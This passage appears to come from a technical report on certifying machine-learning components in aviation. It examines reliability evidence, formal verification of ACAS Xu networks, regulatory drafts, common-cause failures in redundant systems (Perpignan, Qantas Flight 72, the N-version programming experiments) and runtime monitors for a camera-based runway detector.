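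Measurement can still be useful despite these arguments. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. He warns that where they can, merely following a standard may miss opportunities to reduce risk. For a component whose failure would have major effects, an airline could run it in the background and record its outputs without using them. A hundred aircraft flying 3,000 hours each would record 300,000 hours of operation in a year, but the airline would still need a reliable way to tell which outputs were wrong.

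### What architecture and process evidence can add

The usual reply to the test-hours argument is that the 10⁻⁹ ceiling applies to a failure condition, so no single component has to meet it alone. Suppose a catastrophic outcome requires the detector to give a wrong position and a separate check to miss the error. If the detector is wrong at most once in 100,000 hours and the check misses at most one in 10,000 of those errors, the combined rate is at most 10⁻⁹ per hour. Testers could support the detector's figure with 300,000 failure-free hours. To support the check's figure, they would need 30,000 trials in which it was given a wrong position and caught the error every time.

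This calculation works only if the check's misses are independent of the detector's errors. If one detector error in a hundred had a cause that also made the check fail, the combined rate would be about 10⁻⁷. Butler and Finelli made a similar objection to redundant software, showing by calculation that testers would need just as many hours to confirm that separately written programs fail independently at such low rates.

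Littlewood and Rushby's version of the reply avoids part of this difficulty by using the probability that the check is perfect, which Rushby defines as never causing a safety failure. Suppose the check is a short conventional program, and its reviewers conclude that the chance it is imperfect is at most one in 10,000. A perfect check catches every error, so the combined rate is again no higher than 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁴. The reviewers no longer have to show that two imperfect programs fail independently, but they must justify the one in 10,000, which comes mainly from judgement about the development process. The runway detector could not serve as the perfect check, because published tests already show errors in such detectors.

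Regulators do not yet fully accept this reply. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA does not let developers lower the assurance level of a learned component just because it is part of a larger system. Redundancy may therefore make the aircraft safer without reducing the evidence the developer must produce for the component.

### Formal verification and ACAS Xu

Formal verification can cover every input in a defined range, including inputs that nobody tests. The best-known example in aviation involves ACAS Xu, the ACAS X system for drones. Its advice was stored in a table of more than two gigabytes, so researchers trained 45 small prototype neural networks to reproduce it in a few megabytes. Each network takes five numbers, such as the distance and direction of the other aircraft, and scores five possible pieces of advice: no turn, or a weak or strong turn to either side.

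Each network consists of units that output zero if their input is negative and otherwise pass the input on unchanged. A small example shows how a proof can use this. Suppose a network has one input x, between 0 and 1, and adds the outputs of two units:

- The left unit outputs 2x − 1, or zero if that is negative.
- The right unit outputs 1 − 2x, or zero if that is negative.

Each unit can reach 1, so a crude check shows only that the total never exceeds 2. A verification program can prove a tighter limit by considering two cases. If x is at least 0.5, the right unit gives zero and the total is 2x − 1, which is at most 1. If x is below 0.5, the left unit gives zero and the total is 1 − 2x, which is also at most 1. This proves that the total never exceeds 1 for any of the infinitely many inputs between 0 and 1. An ACAS Xu network has 300 units and therefore up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, so the program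 has to rule out large groups of cases at once.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues built such a program, *Reluplex* (2017), and checked ten properties of the networks. For one property, they proved that none of the 42 networks they checked would ever prefer "no turn" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. They refuted another property, which limited the advice a network could give when the two aircraft were far apart in altitude. Some other checks ran out of time, though later programs solve many of these problems much faster.

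A network can have all the listed properties and still allow a collision, because avoiding one depends on a series of decisions. In 2022 Bak and Tran analysed such sequences of decisions for the same prototypes and found starting positions that led to collisions, even though they assumed perfect sensors, immediate turns and an intruder that flew in a straight line. Their result applies to the neural-network prototypes, not the ACAS Xu table, but it shows why proofs about single outputs are not enough. Verifiers also usually assume exact arithmetic, so engineers have to allow for rounding in the aircraft's computer.

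### Why images are harder to specify

For ACAS Xu, engineers can describe "straight ahead and approaching" as ranges of distances, angles and speeds. A 1,024-by-1,024-pixel colour image has more than three million values, and nobody can write down which combinations of them show a concrete runway. Without such a description, a verifier cannot check the requirement to find every concrete runway in the ODD.

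Researchers therefore prove a narrower property, called local robustness, for one stored image at a time, as Elboher and colleagues did with the Airbus runway classifier. Suppose a proof covers changes of up to 2 of 256 brightness levels in each pixel. If the aircraft moves one metre sideways, a pixel at the edge of a white marking may change by 100 levels. The proof does not cover the new view, even though a pilot would barely notice the difference.

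A locally robust answer can still be wrong. If the detector mistakes a taxiway for the runway in the stored image, the proof shows it will make the same mistake on every slightly altered copy. An engineer could instead describe changes in the aircraft's position and calculate the resulting pixels, but the proof would then depend on an accurate model of the camera and the scene. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a US project that ran from 2021 to 2024, evaluated current verification methods and concluded that safety-critical uses still require significant advances.

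### Collins Aerospace's cruise-level adviser

Evidence is easier to collect when a conventional calculation can supply the right answers. Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, chose such a case for an early project with the FAA. Its Recommended Cruise Level function suggests efficient altitudes to the pilot, using a small neural network in place of an algorithm that needs much more computing power. Developers can run the original algorithm on as many flights as they like and compare its answers with the network's. They can't do this for a runway detector, because no conventional program gives the correct position in every image.

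Collins gave the FAA test results and descriptions of the network, its ODD, and its training data and process. The function was at level D, which is for functions whose failure would have minor effects, because it only advises the pilot. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA approved an issue paper, a document that records how the network can meet the existing rules. The approval covers the method for one low-risk function and does not extend to cameras or flight controls.

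### The status of official guidance

In early October 2026, neither regulator had final rules specific to machine learning, and the main industry standard was still a draft.

| Document | Status | Content |
|---|---|---|
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 02 | Published in March 2024 | Guidance for AI Levels 1 and 2, which EASA does not regard as definitive |
| EASA Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Draft; comments closed on 12 August 2026 | Adds reinforcement learning, AI based on explicit logic, and Level 3 |
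| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | Draft; comments closed in March 2026 | General standards for trustworthy AI in aviation |
| FAA roadmap, Version I | Published in July 2024 | Principles and plans, without detailed certification rules |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft; publication planned for 31 December 2026 | Industry standard for developing learned components |

NPA 2025-07, a Notice of Proposed Amendment, is a draft rule that EASA published for comment in response to requirements in the European Union's AI Act. Bailey's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that EASA planned its second proposal for 2026, but in September 2026 AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* still described it as a future step. The work is extensive, with rules to amend in fields from aircraft design and pilot licensing to ground handling, according to EASA's *Terms of Reference for rulemaking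 task RMT.0742*.

ED-324 and ARP6983 are the same standard, which the European organisation EUROCAE and the American organisation SAE International are writing together. In August 2025 the draft's target date was June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). The committee was then working through about 1,800 comments from its first ballot. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now gives the December date. EASA had already worried that the standard might come too late to support its rules.

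The FAA has a different objection, that the draft concentrates too much on how developers work and too little on the finished model. In meetings with industry, the agency said developers should measure characteristics of the model itself, including its expected error, the statistical confidence in its output, and how much the output changes when the input changes slightly. Such measurements would reveal a poor model even if its development process was well documented. Process records can expose a mislabelled dataset or a reused test set that made the measurements look too good, so a convincing case for safety needs both.

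According to the FAA roadmap, the hardest thing to show is innocuity, which broadly means that a component does nothing harmful beyond its intended function. In 2024 the agency estimated that regulators might agree on methods for highly critical learned components in three to five years, but set no date for formal guidance.

The first edition of ED-324/ARP6983 will go no higher than level C, which corresponds to major failure conditions, and will cover only models trained on examples with known answers and frozen before service. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will also initially reject learned components at levels A and B. SAE International and EUROCAE say they set the level C limit because the technology is new, but the limit is also close to the point beyond which testing becomes impractical. A runway detector that only assists pilots on clear days could fall within these limits.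 If the same detector guided an aircraft to the ground in fog, its failure could be hazardous or catastrophic, and the developer could not use the new standard to support the detector's approval.

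## Redundancy, and errors that channels share

If tests cannot show that one runway detector is reliable enough, a developer may install two or three and compare their outputs. Engineers call each separate way of performing a function a "channel". Extra channels protect the aircraft only from errors the channels do not share.

Replication means using identical channels, such as two computers of the same type running the same software. It protects well against failures from wear, because two sound pumps rarely break in the same hour. It does not protect against a design mistake that both copies contain. In 2023, a single flight plan triggered such a mistake and stopped both a British flight-planning system and its backup.

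Dissimilarity means building the channels with different hardware, software or methods. *In-flight upset* (2011), an accident report from the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, describes an example in the Airbus A330, which has five flight control computers of two types, with different hardware and software. Inside each computer, a command channel calculates how to move the control surfaces and a monitor channel repeats the calculation. Separate teams wrote the software for the two channels.

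Channels are independent if the failure of one does not change the probability that another has failed. Engineers can build replicated or dissimilar channels into an aircraft, but they need separate evidence that those channels will fail independently. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, from a group led by David Eckhardt of NASA, points out that redundant hardware succeeds because wear-out failures are generally independent. Software failures cannot automatically be assumed to be independent.

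### Comparing two channels and voting among three

Suppose two computers each estimate how far the aircraft is from the runway centreline. A comparison works as follows:

1. Each computer calculates a distance from its own inputs.
2. A comparator subtracts one distance from the other.
3. If the difference stays above a threshold, say 5 metres, for longer than a set time, say half a second, the comparator reports a disagreement.
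4. The system disconnects or hands over to a backup, because the comparison does not show which computer is wrong.

The threshold and the delay are necessary because even healthy channels rarely agree exactly. They read their sensors at slightly different moments and round numbers differently. A wider threshold or a longer delay causes fewer false alarms, but it also lets larger errors through or lets errors persist longer.

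The Airbus A310 used two different programs in this way to control its slats and flaps. Knight and Leveson explain in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* that the system could disconnect if their outputs differed, because the aircraft could still land safely. Swedish railways also compared two programs, and turned the signals red if the results did not match. Two channels are enough for functions that can safely stop, but guidance in the last seconds of a landing in fog may have to continue, which requires at least a third channel.

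With three channels, a voter can use the median (middle) value. For example, an aircraft may have three sensors that measure angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. If the sensors read 2.3, 2.4 and 50.6 degrees, the median is 2.4, while the average is 18.4. The voter can also reject the third sensor if it stays far from the median, and continue with the other two. But if the readings are 2.3, 50.6 and 50.7 and the first is correct, the voter uses 50.6 and rejects the only accurate sensor.

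| What goes wrong | Two channels compared | Three channels with a median vote |
|---|---|---|
| One channel goes silent | Detected; the other can continue unchecked | Tolerated; the other two continue |
| One channel is clearly wrong | Detected, but not which one | Tolerated; the voter rejects it |
| One channel is wrong by less than the threshold | Missed | Missed, though the median limits the effect |
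| Two channels are wrong in different ways | Detected | Detected if all three differ, but the median may be wrong |
| Two channels are wrong in the same way | Missed | Missed; the voter rejects the sound channel |

### The arithmetic of a shared cause

Suppose each of two channels fails once in 10,000 hours, a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴, or 10⁻⁸.

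Now suppose that 5 per cent of the failures have a cause that disables both channels. These common-cause failures occur at 0.05 × 10⁻⁴, or 5 × 10⁻⁶, per hour, which is 500 times the rate at which two independent channels would both fail. Chance combinations of separate failures add less than 0.2 per cent to the common-cause rate.

A third channel with the same weakness hardly helps. It would reduce the chance of losing every channel in the same hour to 10⁻¹² if all failures were independent, but the chance stays at 5 × 10⁻⁶ if the shared cause disables all three. To bring even the two-channel system below the 10⁻⁷ limit for a hazardous failure condition, the developer would have to cut the fraction of failures that the channels share from 5 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent.

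Testing could not easily confirm such a small fraction, because it would mean about one shared failure in ten million hours. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli conclude that engineers cannot assume independence instead, because the subjective arguments for it are too weak.

### Perpignan, 2008

On 27 November 2008, an Airbus A320 crashed into the sea near Perpignan, in southern France, after two of its three angle-of-attack sensors froze. All seven people on board died. The crew was checking the aircraft's systems in flight because XL Airways Germany was about to return it to its owner, Air New Zealand. The aircraft ran conventional software.

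FlightGlobal reported that maintenance workers had rinsed the aircraft with water three days earlier without protecting the sensors. Water entered at least two of them and froze at cruising altitude. According to Albright (2016), who quotes the French investigators' report, sensors 1 and 2 stuck at 4.2 and 3.8 degrees. A range check would accept both readings, and they were close enough to appear to confirm each other.

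The crew then slowed the aircraft to check its low-speed protection, which should have lowered the nose before a stall. If the true angle of attack had by then risen to 12 degrees, the sensors would have read 4.2, 3.8 and 12. The median would be 4.2, and a voter would reject the sound sensor because its reading was almost 8 degrees away. On the actual flight, the protection did not act, the aircraft stalled, and the crew lost control. Other factors also contributed. The Flight Safety Foundation notes that the crew made the check at a fairly low altitude and had neither training nor experience in such flights.

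Pilots on the forum PPRuNe later disagreed about whether the third sensor had been outvoted. One contributor argued that it had not, because it still gave a correct stall warning. BOAC (2010) thought that it had. They could both be right if the protection needed two sensors to agree but any one sensor could trigger the warning. A warning of that kind still works when two sensors are stuck, but a single faulty sensor can trigger a false warning.

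Angle-of-attack sensors have shared other causes of error. Bureau Veritas' *Angle of attack sensors simultaneous positioning at high angle* (1991) ordered A320 operators to disable a sensor test command, to prevent two sensors from moving to high angles together and causing a pitch-down. Pen Test Partners, a security company, describes a later flight in which two sensors on an A321 stuck at similar values. The aircraft's computers discarded the valid reading from the third sensor and put the aircraft into a descent the pilots had not commanded.

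A majority vote among three runway detectors could give the wrong result if two of them shared a gap in their training. For example, two detectors trained only on asphalt runways might both mistake a dark taxiway for the concrete runway beside it. They would then outvote a third detector that had been trained on concrete runways and had identified the right one.

### Qantas Flight 72

Seven weeks before the Perpignan accident, a failure involving conventional software injured at least 119 people, 12 of them seriously, on a Qantas Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth. The aircraft was cruising at 37,000 feet when one of its three air data inertial reference units, which supply airspeed, altitude and angle of attack to other systems, began to send brief false values marked as valid. Two minutes later, the aircraft pitched down sharply, throwing people against the ceiling.

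The A330's computers used the median of the three units for most measurements, but not for angle of attack. Sensor 1 is on the left side of the fuselage, while sensors 2 and 3 are close together on the right. When the aircraft slips sideways through the air, both right-hand sensors can be wrong in the same way and outvote the correct one on the left. A test flight in December 1991 exposed this problem in an earlier design. Airbus then changed the calculation to use the average of sensors 1 and 2, with these safeguards:

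- If either sensor moved too far from the median of all three, the computer held the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
- If the deviation lasted more than one second, the computer rejected that unit's air data for the rest of the flight.
- At the end of the 1.2 seconds, the computer accepted the current average once, without comparing it with the median or limiting how fast it had changed.

These rules handled a single spike and a stuck sensor. They failed if one spike lasted less than a second and another was present exactly when the 1.2 seconds ended. On Flight 72, the second spike reached 50.6 degrees while the working sensor read 2.3, and the computer averaged the two to get about 26. It treated that average as a dangerously high angle and commanded 10 degrees of nose-down elevator. For almost two seconds, the captain's control stick had no effect on the pitch.

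The redundant computers did not prevent the pitch-down because their software followed the same rule. Separate teams had written the command and monitor software, but from the same specification, so both channels accepted the spike. The channels detected a disagreement only because they had read the spike at slightly different moments. The first computer then handed control of the elevators to a second, which ran the same algorithm and commanded another pitch-down less than three minutes after the first.

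Airbus had considered spikes when it assessed the design, but concluded that no failure of a single unit could cause this kind of pitch-down. The only dangerous case it found was two units giving wrong angles at the same time, with a calculated probability below 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. The calculation relied on failure analyses from the units' manufacturers. It could be accurate for faults inside the units and still be a poor guide to the risk from an outside cause, such as water in two sensors.

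The ATSB found no other case in more than 28 million flight hours of the A330 and the related A340. It rated the effect as hazardous and judged the observed rate acceptable for that severity, but Airbus redesigned the algorithm anyway. Investigators never established what triggered the false values. A particle strike, also suspected in the 2025 A320 incident, remained a possible cause.

A filter for a learned component could have a similar gap. The landing system in the earlier example ignored any change in position that lasted fewer than three frames. If a detector alternated between right and wrong answers, each error might be too short to trigger a rejection rule, but the filter could still accept a new value during one of those errors.

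### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

The mistake behind Flight 72 was in the specification, so writing the software twice could not remove it. N-version programming runs several separately written programs on the same input and uses the majority's answer. In 1986 Knight and Leveson published a test of whether such programs fail independently when the specification is sound.

Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification without discussing it with each other. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. To enter the experiment, a program had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases. The researchers then ran all 27 on one million new cases and compared their answers with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

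Six of the programs never failed, and the average failure rate across all of them was 0.07 per cent. But at least two programs failed on the same input in 1,255 cases, whereas independent programs with the same individual failure rates would have produced about 127 such cases. In two cases, eight programs failed together.

Some pairs were much worse than others:

| Programs | Failures of each in a million cases | Shared failures expected if independent | Shared failures observed |
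|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 20 | 323 and 936 | 0.3 | 323 |
| 8 and 25 | 323 and 97 | 0.03 | 94 |
| 3 and 22 | 2,297 and 9,656 | 22 | 52 |
| 7 and 22 | 71 and 9,656 | 0.7 | 0 |

Program 20 failed every time program 8 did, although students at different universities had written the two programs. Programs 7, 12 and 14 all failed on the same 71 cases, so a vote among them would not have helped in those cases.

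Knight and Leveson traced the shared failures they described to gaps in the programmers' understanding, not to the specification. For example, the programs had to recognise when three points lay on a straight line. Three points are in line when the angle at any one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case.

Voting among three programs still reduced the average failure rate to 0.004 per cent, about 18 times lower than for one program. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have been about 0.0001 per cent, more than 600 times lower than for one program. In the NASA-led experiment, which used 20 programs, the average rate fell thirtyfold, from 0.6 per cent for one program to 0.02 per cent for groups of three, but those programs did not fail independently either.

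### Objections to the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students disputed the result. Knight and Leveson quote and respond to their objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

The critics argued that the students had worked casually and that 200 acceptance tests were too few. The reply points out that the programmers had also tested their own work, and that their programs failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments for which failure rates were published. Experience did not prevent shared errors either, as a participant with more than ten years of professional programming experience wrote a program whose failures coincided with those of a program by a student with none.

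The critics also cited a later UCLA experiment that had found only one identical pair among 82 faults removed before acceptance. But different faults can make programs fail on the same input, and a voter compares only their outputs. The UCLA team had not published a test of whether the failures were independent. The experiment's 64-page specification also prescribed many of the algorithms, which left programmers less room to choose different methods.

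Mark Joseph, one of the former students, also objected to the definition of failure. He argued that a voting system gives a wrong result only if the wrong programs agree. Knight and Leveson answered that a system also fails if it gives no answer when one is needed. The better definition depends on the function. On the A310, two different wrong answers would safely disconnect the slats and flaps, but the same disagreement could leave an automatic landing without guidance.

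The experiment's small size is a more serious limit. It covered one problem, and the programs were at most about a thousand lines long. Knight and Leveson accepted that the result might not extend to other programs, and they did not claim that N-version programming never works. Their data still show that engineers cannot assume programs will fail independently just because different people wrote them.

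Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that large language models have made programs so cheap to produce that people are now experimenting with many versions written from one specification. If the same model writes every version, a flaw in the model could cause the same error in all of them.

### Whether two networks make different mistakes

A developer can vary a neural network's design, its starting weights or its training data. Two networks with different designs are still exposed to the same gaps and labelling errors if they train on the same images.

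Training the networks on different data can remove some of these shared causes, but it doesn't make the images themselves any easier. Suppose 1 per cent of images are hard, perhaps because of glare, and each network is wrong on half of them. On the other 99 per cent, each is wrong once in a thousand. Each network's overall error rate is then about 0.6 per cent. If their errors were independent across all images, both would be wrong on about 0.004 per cent. Instead, both are wrong on about 0.25 per cent, about 70 times as many, even if one network's error on a given image doesn't make the other's more likely.

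Developers can measure this overlap by running both networks on the same images and calculating the correlation between their errors. A correlation of 0 means the networks are wrong together as often as expected by chance, and 1 means they are always wrong on the same images. If both networks have the same error rate p and are both wrong on a share j of the images, the correlation is (j − p²) / (p − p²). For example, if each is wrong on 20 per cent of the images and both are wrong on 12 per cent, the correlation is 0.5.

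The same correlation matters far more when errors are rare. At an error rate of 20 per cent, a correlation of 0.05 raises the share of images on which both networks are wrong from 4 to 4.8 per cent. At an error rate of one in 10,000, it makes joint errors about 500 times more common than if the networks erred independently, as in the earlier example of a 5 per cent shared cause. A low correlation measured on a difficult benchmark therefore does not show that two networks are independent enough for an aircraft.

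The results quoted earlier for runway detectors are scores for single models, so they do not show how the errors of different models correlate. As Joseph's objection shows, a correlation would not be enough. A comparator can catch two detectors that put the runway in different wrong places, because they disagree, but not two that mistake the same taxiway for the runway. A useful test would count how often the networks are wrong on the same image and how often their wrong answers differ by less than the comparator's threshold.

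### A second network or radio guidance

An instrument landing system guides aircraft with radio beams from antennas beside the runway. Fog that hides the runway from a camera has little effect on the beams, and an aircraft taxiing near an antenna can distort a beam without affecting the camera image. A camera-based runway detector is therefore likely to share fewer causes of error with radio guidance than with a second neural network that uses the same camera.

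Suppose the runway detector is wrong on one approach in 1,000, mostly because of fog or glare. If a second network is wrong equally often, and half of its errors occur on the same approaches as the detector's, both are wrong on one approach in 2,000. If radio guidance were also wrong on one approach in 1,000, but for unrelated reasons, it and the detector would both be wrong on only one approach in a million. Simultaneous errors would be 500 times rarer with radio guidance than with the second network, although the two are equally reliable on their own.

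Some causes could still affect both the radio guidance and the detector. The two systems might share a power supply or a computer, or the crew might select the wrong runway for both.

Many runways also have no radio guidance, and cameras are attractive partly because they could help there. Satellite navigation uses a physically different source, but the aircraft may be receiving a false signal. Inertial sensors can reveal a sudden jump in the camera's position estimate, but if the system used the camera to set their starting position, they can't reveal an error that was already in the estimate at that point.

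## Monitors that check a learned component during operation

A second runway detector may repeat the first one's mistakes, and many runways have no radio guidance to compare the detector's output with. Developers can also add a runtime monitor, a separate check on a component's inputs, internal state or outputs during operation. The monitor only has to determine whether the aircraft should use the detector's output, without finding the runway itself. If it rejects that output, something else has to take over.

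In its 2024 concept paper, EASA says a system should be able to monitor whether its inputs stay within the operational design domain (ODD), whether its outputs stay within set performance limits and whether its confidence stays high enough, and should record the results. In *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) consider the input check essential, because a performance guarantee applies only to inputs like those used to establish it.

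Dario and colleagues sort monitors into three types, according to whether they check the operating conditions, the input data or the model's behaviour.

### Monitors of the operational design domain

An ODD monitor checks whether the aircraft is in the conditions that engineers designed the component for. It usually reads other sensors as well as the camera. In their runway experiment, Dario and colleagues assumed that satellite navigation would supply the aircraft's position and that inertial sensors would supply its attitude. Their monitor compared six numbers with fixed limits. For instance, the aircraft had to be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway, on a descent path between 2.2 and 3.8 degrees, with no more than 10 degrees of roll.

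The monitor passes or fails each number using thresholds taken directly from the written operational design domain (ODD). Because the monitor consists of explicit rules, engineers can verify it like conventional software.

This monitor would miss the earlier error on a pale concrete runway, because all six numbers are within their limits. The ODD also required clear daylight, but the experimental monitor could not check the weather or the light because the image data did not record them.

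### Monitors of out-of-distribution inputs

An out-of-distribution monitor compares each input with the training data before the model processes it. Dario and colleagues calculated four numbers for each image: brightness, colour saturation, entropy (a measure of how varied the pixels are) and the amount of edges. They fitted a curve to each number's distribution in the training images and set limits that excluded the extremes, for example the outermost 1 per cent. In operation, the monitor rejects an image if any of its four numbers falls outside these limits.

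Suppose almost all the training images have an average brightness between 0.35 and 0.70. Fog that raises an image's average brightness to 0.78 would trigger the monitor's alarm, even if the detector still found the runway.

These four simple numbers contain little information about what an image shows. They stay the same, for example, when the image is turned upside down. If construction has moved the start of a runway and workers have painted temporary markings, the detector may mark the old start while the four numbers hardly change. A monitor has to interpret the scene to recognise unfamiliar content, so it generally needs its own trained model.

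### Monitors of the model's behaviour

A model's scope is the set of inputs for which it gives acceptable answers. Nobody can list that set, because doing so would require the right answer for every possible image. An out-of-model-scope monitor therefore looks for signs of error in the model's internal values or outputs. Dario and colleagues used a method called box abstraction:

1. Run the detector on the training images and record the values in its last internal layer for each runway it finds.
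2. Keep only the values that led to correct detections.
3. Sort them into groups of similar values, and note the lowest and highest of each value in each group.
4. In operation, accept a detection only if its values lie within the limits of at least one group.

For example, suppose the correct detections in one group have a first value between 2 and 5 and a second value between 1 and 3. A new detection with values of 4 and 7 is outside that group because its second value is too high. The group's limits are the threshold, and dividing the data into smaller groups makes them stricter.

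If a taxiway produces the same internal values as a runway, this monitor accepts it. It also has nothing to check when the detector misses the runway and draws no box.

### The runway-detection experiment

Dario and colleagues started with 12,212 synthetic training images from the first LARD dataset and kept the 7,868 (64 per cent) that met their limits on position and attitude. They used 6,410 images of 22 runways to train a small version of the YOLOv5 object detector and 1,458 images of five other runways to validate it. The 2,212 test images each showed one of 79 further runways.

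The detector was wrong on 20.2 per cent of the test images. The researchers measured each monitor by three shares of all the images:

- **Safety gain** is the share on which the detector was wrong and the monitor rejected the image.
- **Residual hazard** is the share on which the detector was wrong and the monitor accepted the image.
- **Availability cost** is the share on which the detector was right but the monitor rejected the image.

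The last column of the table follows from the other three.

| Monitors in use | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Out-of-distribution | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Model scope | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| ODD and out-of-distribution | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% | 19.5% |
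| ODD and model scope | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
| Out-of-distribution and model scope | 7.1% | 13.1% | 20.2% | 18.0% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together the monitors caught 48 per cent of the errors, but they also rejected 39 per cent of the images the detector had got right. The researchers conclude that the three types of monitor complement each other, because their combined safety gain of 9.7 per cent is not far below the 12.7 per cent sum of their separate gains.

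That comparison makes the monitors look better than they were. Rejecting 41 per cent of the images at random, the same share as the three monitors rejected together, would catch about 41 per cent of the errors. The ODD monitor did little better than chance, rejecting 20.5 per cent of the images and catching 23 per cent of the errors, as did the out-of-distribution monitor, which rejected 19 per cent and caught 20 per cent. The model-scope monitor did nearly twice as well as chance, rejecting 11 per cent of the images and catching 20 per cent of the errors.

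For a pilot, the error rate among accepted images matters most, and it fell only from 20.2 to 17.7 per cent. Adding the out-of-distribution monitor to the other two caused another 13 per cent of the images to be rejected without reducing this error rate. Dario and colleagues acknowledge that these monitors reject too many good images for use in safety-critical systems.

### The same monitors on corrupted images

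A second experiment, which used the 15 corrupted versions of each test image described earlier, was more likely to show a benefit from the out-of-distribution monitor. It excluded the ODD monitor, which cannot detect such corruption. The table shows the results for four of the 15 versions, converted into shares of the wrong and right answers.

| Corruption | Images the detector got wrong | Out-of-distribution monitor: wrong / right answers rejected | Model-scope monitor: wrong / right answers rejected |
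|---|---|---|---|
| Slight fog | 24% | 37% / 41% | 21% / 10% |
| Strong fog | 29% | 96% / 94% | 27% / 13% |
| Medium frosted-glass blur | 39% | 16% / 22% | 16% / 18% |
| Strong noise | 82% | 100% / 100% | 6% / 46% |

The out-of-distribution monitor recognised strong fog reliably, but it could not identify which foggy images the detector would get wrong. In five of the 15 versions it rejected every image, which stops every error but leaves the aircraft without camera guidance. Dario and colleagues consider a high rejection rate acceptable for rare conditions, which is reasonable if the ODD excludes those conditions. Frosted-glass blur is a more serious problem, because the monitor accepted most of the images while the detector's error rate nearly doubled.

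In strong noise, the model-scope monitor rejected almost half of the right answers but only 6 per cent of the wrong ones. A likely reason is that the noise made the detector miss many runways, which left the monitor with no detection to check. The monitor and the detector also share a network, so a corrupted image can disturb both.

### Geometric consistency

A runway has a known shape, so a program can check whether the detected corners fit it. Satellite navigation receivers use a similar method, called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring, to check whether their distances from several satellites agree on one position. In 2025 Valentin and colleagues adapted it to runway images:

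1. The network gives a position and an uncertainty for each of the four corners.
2. A program finds the aircraft position and attitude that best fit all four.
3. From that result, it calculates where each corner should appear in the image.
4. It divides each mismatch by the stated uncertainty, squares it and adds up the squares.
5. If the total is above a threshold, it rejects the whole set of corners.

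Four corners give eight image coordinates, and the aircraft's position and attitude take six numbers to describe, which leaves two for the check. Three visible corners would give only six coordinates, leaving none for the check, so even badly wrong corners could fit perfectly.

If the errors match the stated uncertainties, the chance that a sound set of corners produces a total above t is e^(−t/2). Engineers can therefore choose a false-alarm rate and calculate the threshold from it. A threshold of 9.2 gives a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, and 13.8 gives 0.1 per cent.

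The result depends on good calibration. Suppose the squared mismatches add up to 10 when the stated uncertainty is 1 pixel, which exceeds the 9.2 threshold. If the stated uncertainty were 2 pixels, the total would be 2.5, and the same corners would pass. Stated uncertainties that are too small cause more false alarms. Valentin and colleagues suggest increasing their network's stated uncertainties by about 20 per cent. Without that correction, a threshold meant to give 1 per cent false alarms would give about 4 per cent.

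The check was tested on the model's predictions for 1,261 images, with the predicted far end of the runway shifted by 184 metres, the size of an error the model had made. The shifted cases were clearly separate from the normal ones. This is good evidence that the check can detect one kind of large error, but the test did not cover a range of natural mistakes.

The check misses errors that are consistent across all four corners. If the detector marks an identical parallel runway 300 metres to the left of the correct one, the corners fit perfectly and the program calculates a position 300 metres too far to the right. This mistake is plausible, since about 64 per cent of the images in LARD 2.0 come from airports with parallel runways. Valentin and colleagues (2026) had to add a coloured mark to such images to tell the model which runway to find. Comparing the calculated position with satellite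 navigation could expose the error if the satellite position was correct.

Other consistency checks compare successive frames or look for bounding boxes with an impossible shape or position. A detected runway position that jumps 50 pixels in a tenth of a second should trigger an alarm, but a steady error would not.

### Uncertainty estimates and ensembles

A monitor can also reject answers for which the model outputs a high uncertainty. During training, the network receives a penalty based on its predicted uncertainty σ and its actual error e, usually e²/(2σ²) + ln σ. If the error is 2 pixels, the penalty is 2.0 for a predicted uncertainty of 1 pixel, 1.2 for 2 pixels and 1.5 for 4 pixels. The penalty is lowest when the predicted uncertainty equals the size of the error. A monitor might then reject any corner with a predicted uncertainty above 3 pixels.

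EASA distinguishes two sources of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty comes from randomness in the data, such as camera noise, and some of it always remains. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, such as a runway type absent from the training data, and developers can reduce it by adding examples of what is missing. A network trained with this penalty learns to estimate mainly aleatory uncertainty, so its estimates can be unreliable on unfamiliar images, such as those from the foggy approach to Charlotte.

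Conformal prediction replaces the network's own estimate of its error with a margin measured on images kept out of training. If the corner error was below 4 pixels on 95 per cent of those images, the system adds a margin of 4 pixels to every new prediction. This range should contain the true corner about 95 per cent of the time, but only if the new images resemble the ones used to measure the margin.

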